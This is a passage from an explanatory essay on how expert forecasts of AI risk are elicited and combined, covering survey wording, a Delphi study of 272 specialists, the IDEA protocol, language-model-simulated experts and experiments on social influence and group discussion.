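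A smaller difference in wording also changes the answers. A researcher asked for the year by which some milestone has a 50% chance of happening might say 2045, while a similar colleague asked for the chance that it happens by 2045 might say 30%. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities tended to give later forecasts than people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Perhaps people asked for the year with a 50% chance assume that it must come fairly soon, whereas people asked for a probability feel free to give a very low number. AI Impacts gave each version to about half of its respondents, fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so its estimate of 2047 is a compromise between the two versions.

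Researchers gave inconsistent answers about extinction. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. A separate group estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. An outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI-related cause. Naming the cause probably made the outcome easier to picture.

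The surveys are still useful, especially for tracking change. A bias in the wording affects every round that uses the same words, so changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Both dates moved much earlier, which is decent evidence that researchers' expectations really had changed. Anyone running a new survey can likewise give random halves of the panel different wordings and publish both results ahead of any average, so that readers know if the answers differ by decades.

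A question about catastrophe also needs a deadline, a threshold and a rule for deciding whether AI caused the harm. Suppose a terrorist consults a chatbot for a few hours and later releases a virus that kills two million people. Two experts could agree about how likely this is and still give very different probabilities of an "AI catastrophe", because only one of them counts it.

The 2023 answers are out of date because the respondents had not seen later advances in AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in May 2024, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them in 2025. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before Claude Sonnet 4.5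 existed, so their opinions were already 21 months old at publication.

### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

People who publish at AI conferences know how the systems work, but many have never studied how they might cause a disaster. People who work on AI risk have studied those dangers, but may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but that record comes from short-run questions, and they may know little about the technology. It therefore makes sense to ask more than one group and keep the results separate, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it compares its expert panel with superforecasters.

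AI Impacts started from a list of everyone who had published in certain venues, so it knew who had not taken part. About 15% of those it contacted replied. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead looked for specialists in AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their panel of 272 people from 37 countries is one of the largest to have rated many different AI risks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

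The team recruited panellists by emailing people from its own database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and approaching others through professional networks. It could track responses only from the database and the nominated colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 panellists (40%) therefore came through the public form and the networks, for which the response rate is unknown.

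A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose a fifth of the people on a list reply, and on average they put the chance of some catastrophe at 20%. The average for the whole list would be 8% if the rest would have said 5%, but still 20% if the rest would have given the same answer, and we can't tell from the replies alone which is the case.

People who volunteer for a study of AI risk through a public form probably care about the subject more than most, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. This seems likely to push the estimates up, though someone who thinks the field is overexcited might also volunteer to say so. If colleagues nominate the members instead, they tend to recommend people whose judgement they respect, which often means people who agree with them, so each new member adds less independent evidence than a stranger would.

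Self-selection has partial remedies. Researchers can record how each person joined and report each group's answers separately, so readers can see whether self-nominated members gave much higher estimates than invited ones. Researchers can also choose a random sample of the people who didn't reply and pay them to answer three or four of the questions, which costs far less than persuading everybody to complete a long survey. The invitation should not advertise a conclusion, because an email about "the urgent dangers of AI" would recruit different people from one about "the future of AI".

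### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which participants see the group's answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people, or 79% of the panel, completed all of them.

The researchers used an existing list of 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. For each one, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures aimed at AI. In the other, governments and organisations make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Participants also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries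 were to each risk, and how responsible various groups were for dealing with it.

Participants gave their first answers privately, and reasons were optional. In later rounds, they saw histograms of the group's ratings and other participants' anonymous comments, with a summary above the comments. In the researchers' example, for the risk that AI pursues goals of its own, the summary above the twelve comments is labelled as AI-generated. It reports both sides, including people who thought the risk implausible with current systems. But everyone who reads only the summary gets the same selection and emphasis, so a poor one could mislead the whole panel at once. A safer design would show each reader the comments in a random order, followed by the summary.

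These are the five risks with the highest average severity, with the probability that participants gave to catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Specialists on the panel | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
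| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, all 24 were still at least 5%, and three from the table were above 10%, as were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The order of the top five means little, because their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The intervals describe how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar people, but they don't account for the possibility that similar people are wrong in the same direction.

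The definition of a catastrophe partly explains these startling numbers. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. The scale describes the financial version as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An expert who adds up five years of AI-assisted fraud could easily reach the threshold, while one who takes "economic collapse" literally would not. Forecasting tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have produced figures of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues note that their threshold was something like 800 million deaths.

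Combining the 18 risks into a single probability would also be a mistake, because they are not independent. The categories overlap (a bioweapon that AI helped to design fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities), and one bad development could set off several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers against inferring it.

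### Three choices that affect how to read it

Participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, except in a question about their top concerns. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out people who know nothing about a subject, but it means that different people rated different risks. If specialists in environmental harm are more pessimistic than specialists in cyberattacks, environmental harm will look worse even if the dangers are equal. People also tend to specialise in what worries them, which Saeri and colleagues mention as a possible source of inflated estimates.

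All 272 panellists could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), and specialists also rated both among the most severe. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among panellists' concerns and twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Non-specialists may exaggerate the problem, or it may matter in ways the severity scale doesn't measure. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two questions were worded differently and answered by different sets of people. If everyone had rated a few of the same risks on the full scale, researchers could have measured how pessimistic each group was in general and adjusted for it.

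To save time, the researchers also pre-filled later rounds with participants' earlier answers. This is understandable given the number of ratings, and it may have kept some people from drifting towards the group. But it makes unchanged answers hard to interpret, because a panellist might have read her colleagues' arguments and kept her view, or just clicked through to the next page. It would be better to show people their old answer next to an empty box, or to make them choose between "keep" and "change" and give a reason for either.

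Readers would therefore want to know how far answers moved between rounds, but the published analysis gives no figures for this. The team has put its data online, so others may be able to work it out. They should compare only the 214 people who stayed to the end. If the 58 who left held unusual opinions, the spread would narrow between rounds even if nobody changed their mind.

Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of ratings lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority lay exactly on the median. They set this majority at more than 60% in their description of the methods but more than 50% in a supplement. They applied the rule to vulnerability and responsibility but not to the probabilities of catastrophe, on which the panel disagreed sharply. It would therefore be wrong to report that experts "reached consensus" on a 21.5% chance of catastrophe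 from dangerous capabilities.

Consensus was most common at the extremes. Experts reached it in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Experts may well agree most about who is in the greatest danger. But the top of the scale also hides disagreement, since someone who thinks a group is very vulnerable and someone who thinks it is ten times worse off must both give the maximum rating of five.

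The researchers list other limits. Participants were specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and such people often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Among those who stated their region, 79% came from Europe or North America. The phrase "pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately brief, so different people may have imagined different policies. The researchers rightly describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk are worried about a wide range of harms, but much weaker evidence that the chance of any one catastrophe is 20% and not 5%.

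### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Hemming and colleagues (2018) wrote the standard guide to it, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. As in a Delphi study, people answer twice, but in IDEA they talk to one another between rounds.

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
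2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and reasons, and talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate, again in private.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates.

Experts give their first estimates privately before the discussion, so nobody can wait to hear what the most senior person thinks. They also give their second estimates privately, so an expert who was outnumbered in the meeting doesn't have to give way in front of the others, and one who was persuaded doesn't have to admit it. The organisers keep both sets of answers and can see who changed their estimate and in which direction.

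In IDEA's four-step question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value for a quantity, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the two extremes. In the original version the extremes come first, which makes her consider how she could be wrong in both directions before she settles on a number. She also chooses her own level of confidence. When researchers instead ask for a range that will contain the truth 90% of the time, people usually give one that is much too narrow.

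The organisers then have to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 10% to 40%, with a best guess of 20%, and is 70% confident in her range. The simple method in Hemming's guide multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by the desired confidence divided by the stated confidence. For 90% confidence, the multiplier is 90/70, or about 1.29, so the lower end moves from 10 to 12.9 points below the best guess, and the upper end from 20 to 25.7 points above it. Her 90% range is then about 7% to 46%. Murray and his colleagues use a more elaborate method, fitting a probability distribution to all four answers.

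Murray and colleagues applied the protocol to ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each step of an attack, the specialists considered an imaginary AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder, and estimated how likely criminals with that system would be to succeed. With ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, each specialist faced up to 50 four-step questions in each of two rounds, and gave written reasons. The organisers reduced this number by leaving out steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online workshop and questioned the specialists about their reasoning. According to the team's methodology paper, a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, which helps to explain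 why so few specialists took part.

Not all the private answers were of high quality. One specialist estimated criminals' activity or success with AI at a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. A group verdict alone would have hidden both oddities. Because the organisers had each person's answers and reasons, they could ask whether each oddity was a mistake or a considered opinion.

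The organisers also checked whether specialists who were far from the group's average expressed more uncertainty, as one might expect of someone who knows that eight equally informed colleagues disagree with her. The rank correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 across the nine specialists, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation is not necessarily a fault, because a lone dissenter may know something the others don't.

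Experts can also copy from the people who run the study. Murray and his team drafted the figures for attacks without AI and asked specialists to review them, which is quicker than asking for fresh estimates but makes it easy for a reviewer to approve the numbers without much scrutiny. To test this, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but he was only one reviewer and might not have noticed smaller errors. The test takes so little effort that other researchers could use it routinely, provided that they tell participants about it afterwards.

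### Experts simulated by a language model

Specialists are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues tried replacing them. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. One profile in the methodology paper is a "red team operator", who attacks clients' systems to test them. The prompts had the model analyse the benchmark task, propose a range, check its answer for over- or underconfidence and then give a final estimate. The researchers averaged the results. They tried adding a second round but dropped it because it made no significant difference.

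The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from those of the nine human specialists by less than 6% on average, and never by more than 15%. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were sometimes as much as 70% lower. These differences compound when the steps are multiplied together. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

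The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a weaker one, even though they were told in the prompt that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. The human estimates of total risk rose steadily with capability, but the humans had seen all the tasks side by side, which made it easy to be consistent.

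Five profiles given to one model don't amount to five judges, because all the answers come from the same training data. Telling the model to be a different person changes its emphasis but not what it has learned, so averaging many runs gives a very precise estimate of a single judge's opinion. If, for illustration, its answers have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the effective number of judgements gives 1.2 for five profiles and never more than 1.25 for any number of them. Nine human experts with the average correlation of 0.39 that Cooke found on his panels would count as 2.2 judgements.

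The close match with human probabilities is weaker support than it seems, because the nine humans might be wrong too. The model was also trained on a great deal of writing by security specialists, which partly explains why it agrees with them. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though they are trained on much of the same text.

Simulated experts can still test a questionnaire for ambiguous wording before the human experts see it, or suggest considerations that the organisers forgot. When the model's estimates fell as the tasks got harder, the researchers sensibly wondered whether they had ranked the tasks wrongly. A study that uses simulated estimates should report them separately from the human ones and count each underlying model once.

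### Why some platforms hide the crowd's forecast

On public forecasting sites, people arrive one after another and can usually see earlier forecasts. These are nearly the conditions for an information cascade. Metaculus, a site where anyone can post probabilities for future events, deals with this by hiding the community's forecast for a while after a question opens. It says the first forecasts would otherwise carry too much weight, because later forecasters would start from them.

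Hiding the crowd's forecast at first is close to the remedy Banerjee proposed for diners who choose between restaurants one after another. How long it should stay hidden depends on the question. Hiding a forecast about next week's news for a few days would make it useless to anyone who wants to act on it, but a forecast about 2040 can stay hidden for a month.

Prediction markets can't hide the current forecast in this way, because traders need to see a price. Hiding a forecast on one site also doesn't stop people from seeing estimates elsewhere. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI on Metaculus has probably seen other surveys, and may have read a famous researcher's recent comments on it. Researchers who want independent impressions should therefore ask participants which published estimates they remember. Asking doesn't undo the influence of those estimates, but it lets researchers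 compare the answers of people who remember a figure with the answers of people who don't.

Many people will move towards the crowd's forecast once they see it, some because they have learned something and some because it feels safer. A forecasting site can save each person's last forecast from before they saw the crowd's and score it separately when the question resolves. For AI questions that resolve within a year or two, this would show whether moving towards the crowd made people more accurate.

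## Whether exchanging reasons makes a group more accurate

People who see a crowd's forecast usually move towards it, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether this makes them more accurate. The results differ partly because people see only one another's numbers in some experiments, also read reasons in others, and talk in others. Nearly all the experiments use questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, so researchers can measure accuracy, which nobody can yet do for a forecast about 2100.

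### Seeing only other people's numbers

The best-known evidence against showing people one another's estimates comes from an experiment in Zurich. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer to two of the questions, everybody's answers to another two, and no information about others' answers to the remaining two. Students earned money only for answers within 40% of the truth, so they gained nothing by conforming.

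When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's answers. With feedback, a range built from the most central answers had to include about one more answer on each side before it contained the true value. Students also grew more confident.

Farrell (2011) objected in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that seeing other people's answers had made individual students more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered in *Reply to Farrell* that this is to be expected when people converge, and that it doesn't make the group wiser.

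Both sides can be right, as the earlier example of three people who guess 10, 20 and 60 shows. The truth is 40 and their average is 30. If each moves three-quarters of the way towards the average, their guesses become 25, 27.5 and 37.5. All three are now closer to the truth, and their average squared error has dropped from 566.7 to 129.2. But the group's average is still 30, and the truth now lies outside the range of their guesses. Seeing the others' answers therefore helps someone who wants a good answer for herself, but it doesn't help a government that averages the panel's answers. The government may also trust the narrow range too much.

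The group's error fell slightly in Zurich, but learning had little to do with it. Most of the students' guesses were too low, but a few were enormous. For the murder question, the true figure was 198. The geometric mean of the first guesses, which limits the effect of huge ones, was 174, but the ordinary average was 838. The researchers showed students the ordinary average, which led those with low guesses to raise them, and this happened to bring them closer to the true figure.

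Mavrodiev and colleagues built a mathematical model of this experiment and concluded that whether social influence helps or harms depends on where the group starts. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) uses a later version of the model and finds that influence helps only if the group's initial error is large. This result is hard to apply to a panel on AI risk, because the organisers can't know how large that error is.

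Seeing other people's estimates seems to improve individual accuracy mostly in the first round of sharing. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.9 before they saw any other answers, 10.0 in the next round and 9.8 in the last. Further rounds of sharing only numbers would probably have increased agreement but barely improved accuracy.

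Paying people for their own accuracy may make convergence worse. In *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), participants who were paid this way and could see others' responses moved towards the group's average, which reduced diversity and made the group less accurate. Each person reduced their own expected error but withheld their information from the group, as Banerjee's diners did from those behind them. A panel that pays its members for individual accuracy should therefore base the payment on their first, private estimates.

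### When one person carries more weight

Suppose five experts give estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Their average is 40. But if the person who says 100 carries half the weight, and the other four share the rest equally, the group settles at 62.5:

0.5 × 100 + 0.125 × (10 + 20 + 30 + 40) = 62.5

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested how such unequal influence affects real groups. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. In some groups, each person could see the answers of the same number of contacts. In others, one central person was connected to everyone else. A control group saw nobody else's answers. The participants exchanged numbers but no reasons. In the equal networks, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their estimates. In the centralised networks, the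 central person's opinion dominated, and the group's average was more likely to get worse.

When people move towards the group's average, that average stays the same if they all move by the same fraction. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) explain in *Reply to Bruggeman* that it can improve if more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates. In the example above, suppose the truth is 30. If the person who said 30 stays put, those who said 10, 20 and 40 move halfway to the average of 40, and the one who said 100 moves all the way, the new average is 33. But if the person who said 100 stays put and the other four move halfway, the average rises to 46. If the others keep moving towards each new average while she never moves, they will all eventually say 100, even though she has no special position in the network.

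There is some evidence that accurate people revise their answers less. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, clinicians whose initial answers were less accurate made larger revisions. But their training and practice had given them some idea of how much they knew. People who forecast the effects of AI in 2100 have had no such practice, so those who revise least may have the best evidence or may just be stubborn.

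A central voice can also improve a group's answer. In the example, 62.5 is a better estimate than 40 if the truth is 70. Almaatouq and colleagues found a more general pattern when they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates. Groups did better with equal influence when the first estimates looked like a bell curve, but with unequal influence when a few estimates were far larger than the rest.

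To see why, suppose the estimate of 100 were 1,000 and the truth were 30. The plain average is now 220, because one extreme guess dominates it. If one person, picked at random, carries half the weight, then four times out of five that person is one of the other four, and the group's estimate is between 141 and 153. The fifth time, it is the person who said 1,000, and the group's estimate is about 513. Unequal influence therefore improves the answer in most cases but makes it far worse in the rest, and the average squared error rises from 36,100 to about 57,500. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that in their theoretical analysis they count how often giving one person more influence helps, not how much it helps or harms on average.

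The plain average causes the problem in this example, and the median would have given exactly 30 without a leader. One extreme answer can distort an average of probabilities only so far, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Estimates of economic damage, or of the year a technology will arrive, have no such ceiling. An organiser who worries about extreme answers to these questions would do better to change the formula than to appoint a leader.

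### Reading written reasons

An expert who sees only a colleague's number can tell that they disagree, but not whether the colleague knows something she doesn't. If experts also exchange rationales (the written reasons for their numbers), they can in principle move towards the better argument instead of the nearest cluster of estimates.

Most of the evidence comes from Delphi studies. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than either ordinary discussion groups or the averaged answers of people who worked separately. But many of the studies asked students almanac questions, and many gave participants only a median or a range as feedback. The review is therefore better evidence for anonymity and letting people revise their answers than for exchanging reasons.

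In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, Rowe and Wright (1996) asked some participants simply to forecast again, showed others the group's statistics first, and showed the rest both the statistics and other people's reasons. People who read reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. This is encouraging, because people who are merely conforming will move towards the group's view whether or not there are good reasons for it.

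Other comparisons are less clear. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, cite a marketing study by Best (1974), in which a Delphi group that received reasons along with statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics. They also cite Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), who found that either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. So reasons probably improve accuracy, but the direct comparisons are few and small.

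The effect is much clearer for problems that have a provable answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, more than confidence, explain the good performance of reasoning groups*, used puzzles like this one. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Many people reply that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

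When the researchers gave people who were wrong a written argument for the right answer, with no sign of how confident its author was, many changed their minds. Hardly anyone who was right was persuaded by an argument for a wrong answer. In a live group, a confident majority could produce the same agreement, and an observer couldn't tell whether argument or pressure had caused it, but here the argument was enough to change people's minds.

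Anyone who follows the reasoning about Linda can see that it is correct. But no argument about the chance of an AI catastrophe is a proof, and a clever person can argue persuasively for 1% or for 50%. Readers have to judge how much weight to give each consideration, and the puzzles don't test this skill.

### Talking it over

Gürçay and colleagues tested whether a short conversation makes estimates more accurate. University of Pennsylvania students answered 16 questions on subjects such as the height of the tallest building and the divorce rate. About a third answered each question twice on their own. The others were in groups of 8 to 10. They answered each question privately, saw their group's estimates and confidence ratings, discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds, and then answered again privately.

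Students who talked to each other improved on 12 of the 16 questions, while those who worked alone didn't significantly improve on any. When those who talked estimated the height of the tallest building, which is 2,723 feet, their median error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet in groups whose members earned money for individual accuracy, and from 2,093 to 948 feet in groups that earned it for collective accuracy. Overall, the kind of accuracy the researchers paid for made no consistent difference. Discussion didn't improve students' guesses of the percentage of Americans who have a pet.

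The researchers also reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measure and tests, and concluded that social influence had helped there too. But their main comparisons are of individuals' errors, which can shrink when people converge even if the group's average doesn't improve. Farrell and the Zurich team had the same disagreement, and a new statistical test can't settle it. However, converging on an unchanged average wouldn't have helped with the tallest building if nearly everyone had guessed far too low, so on at least some questions people may have done more than converge.

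It is also unclear how much the students' reasons contributed, since they saw one another's numbers before they chatted. Gürçay and colleagues could describe much of what happened with a formula in which each person's second answer is a weighted average of her first answer and the group's median. The more people she expected to do worse than her, the more weight she gave her own answer. In a group of ten, someone who expected three others to do worse would give 30% of the weight to her first answer and 70% to the median. The formula doesn't include anything people said, yet it predicted an improvement on 15 of the 16 questions.

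When the researchers looked at the chats, they found that groups whose members changed their estimates tended to be more accurate, which they attribute to open-mindedness. This evidence is weak because the three people who classified the comments agreed no better than chance about which ones contained a change of estimate, and everything they recorded explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

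In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) avoided some of these problems by measuring the accuracy of the averages. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

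This result is striking because four groups contain only 20 people. A group of five can throw out a ridiculous answer that would distort a large average, and someone who knows the height of one building can reason from it aloud. The groups also couldn't hear one another, so a mistake in one didn't spread to the rest. A panel of 40 AI experts could likewise split into eight groups of five instead of meeting as one. However, these groups would be less independent than those in Buenos Aires if their members had all read the same reports.

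The best evidence on real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a tournament funded by the US government. In *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams. The teams were more accurate at forecasting world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be due to better forecasters choosing to collaborate.

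But Gürçay and colleagues point out that besides exchanging reasons, team members shared information, motivated one another and corrected obvious errors. A teammate's reminder that a question closes on Friday, for example, may improve a forecaster's score without any argument. The project later put its best forecasters together in elite teams, which improved their accuracy further, but these forecasters also had unusual talent and could see how their earlier forecasts had turned out.

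### How discussion goes wrong

The main reason to hold a discussion is that each person knows something the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups bring this knowledge out. They asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good qualities, four bad ones and some neutral ones. When every student read the full list, 83% of groups chose him. In another version, every student knew his four bad qualities, but each knew only a different two of the good ones. The group still had all the information between them, but only 24% of groups chose him.

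Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no individual can see the best choice until people combine what they know. Groups miss that choice partly because facts that more people know are more likely to be mentioned. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, and a fact they all know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). A larger group widens this gap, because more people can mention the shared fact but still only one can mention the other.

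*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Whether they talked face to face or through a computer made no difference, but groups that brought up more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions. These experiments exaggerate the danger because the researchers deliberately arranged the facts to mislead. Even so, people at a meeting about AI risk could easily spend an hour on a famous paper they have all read and never hear about the failed experiment one of them ran last month. It would help to ask each person beforehand what they know that the others probably don't.

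Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which is called group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, in private, the people from Boulder gave more liberal answers than before, and those from Colorado Springs mostly gave more conservative ones. The members of each group also agreed more with one another.

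Groups can polarise without social pressure. If most members lean one way, most of their arguments will too, so each person hears more new arguments for that side than for the other. Isenberg (1986), in *Group Polarization*, reviewed the research and found that people also compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to look good, but that the exchange of arguments tends to have the larger effect. An anonymous exchange of rationales would therefore not prevent polarisation if everyone already agreed.

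A group is sometimes right to become more extreme. As in the cascade example, people whose separate evidence points the same way should end up more confident than any of them was at the start. But if they all rely on the same three articles, hearing the same reasons from five colleagues should not change their confidence. Organisers who see a group move towards an extreme should ask whether its members learned new facts or heard familiar ones again.

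Even writing down reasons in private can make judgements less accurate. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking when they just tasted the jams, but 0.11 when they first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The students who wrote down reasons had apparently focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and abandoned sensible preferences.

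Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found something similar to the jam result for forecasts, in *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*. Basketball fans who analysed their reasons before predicting the results of tournament games were less accurate than fans who didn't. These fans had seen hundreds of games, so their hunches contained real knowledge that they couldn't easily explain. AI researchers have no comparable experience of AI transitions. Their hunches are more likely to reflect temperament or the opinions of people around them, so asking for reasons is likely to do less harm. As a precaution, organisers can ask for a quick numerical estimate before the reasons and another one after, and keep both.

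### How far this applies to forecasts for 2100

Gürçay and colleagues cite an idea from Laughlin and Ellis (1986) that explains many of these results: a group can do as well as its best member if she can demonstrate to the others that she is right. This is easy with the puzzle about Linda and harder with the height of a building, though a student who remembers the figure can at least explain where she read it. In Gürçay's experiment, no group's second answers, taken together, were as accurate as its best member's first answer, presumably because the others couldn't tell who the best member was.

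Some disagreements about AI risk include questions with demonstrable answers. If one expert thinks a catastrophe is unlikely because she believes AI can't find software flaws by itself, a colleague can show her the test results. If another has multiplied five probabilities as though they were independent when they aren't, a statistician can point out the mistake. Exchanging reasons should help with these questions about as much as it does in the laboratory, provided that people give their own estimates first, know different things, and don't give anyone's opinion more weight because of seniority or stubbornness.

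The rest of the disagreement is less like anything in the experiments. Two experts may accept the same test results and still disagree about whether governments will react in time, or whether AI is more like nuclear weapons than electricity. Neither can demonstrate that she is right. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding is stronger on questions without a known answer. They also noted that long-term predictions can change what happens. A forecast of catastrophe may lead governments to act and prevent it, so a forecast that proves wrong was not necessarily a mistake.

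The Good Judgment Project's teams came closest to this kind of forecasting, but they could check most of their answers within a year. With forecasts for 2100, greater agreement among experts after a discussion doesn't show that the discussion went well, because every failure described above also produces agreement. It would be more useful to ask each expert which claim changed their estimate, since other people can often check the claim even when they can't check the forecast.

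## What happened when experts and forecasters argued about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and encouraged them to persuade one another. It ran a tournament with 169 participants in 2022 and a more intensive debate among 22 people in 2023. At the end of each project, the two sides still disagreed widely about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

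### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. The experts included published AI researchers, people with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

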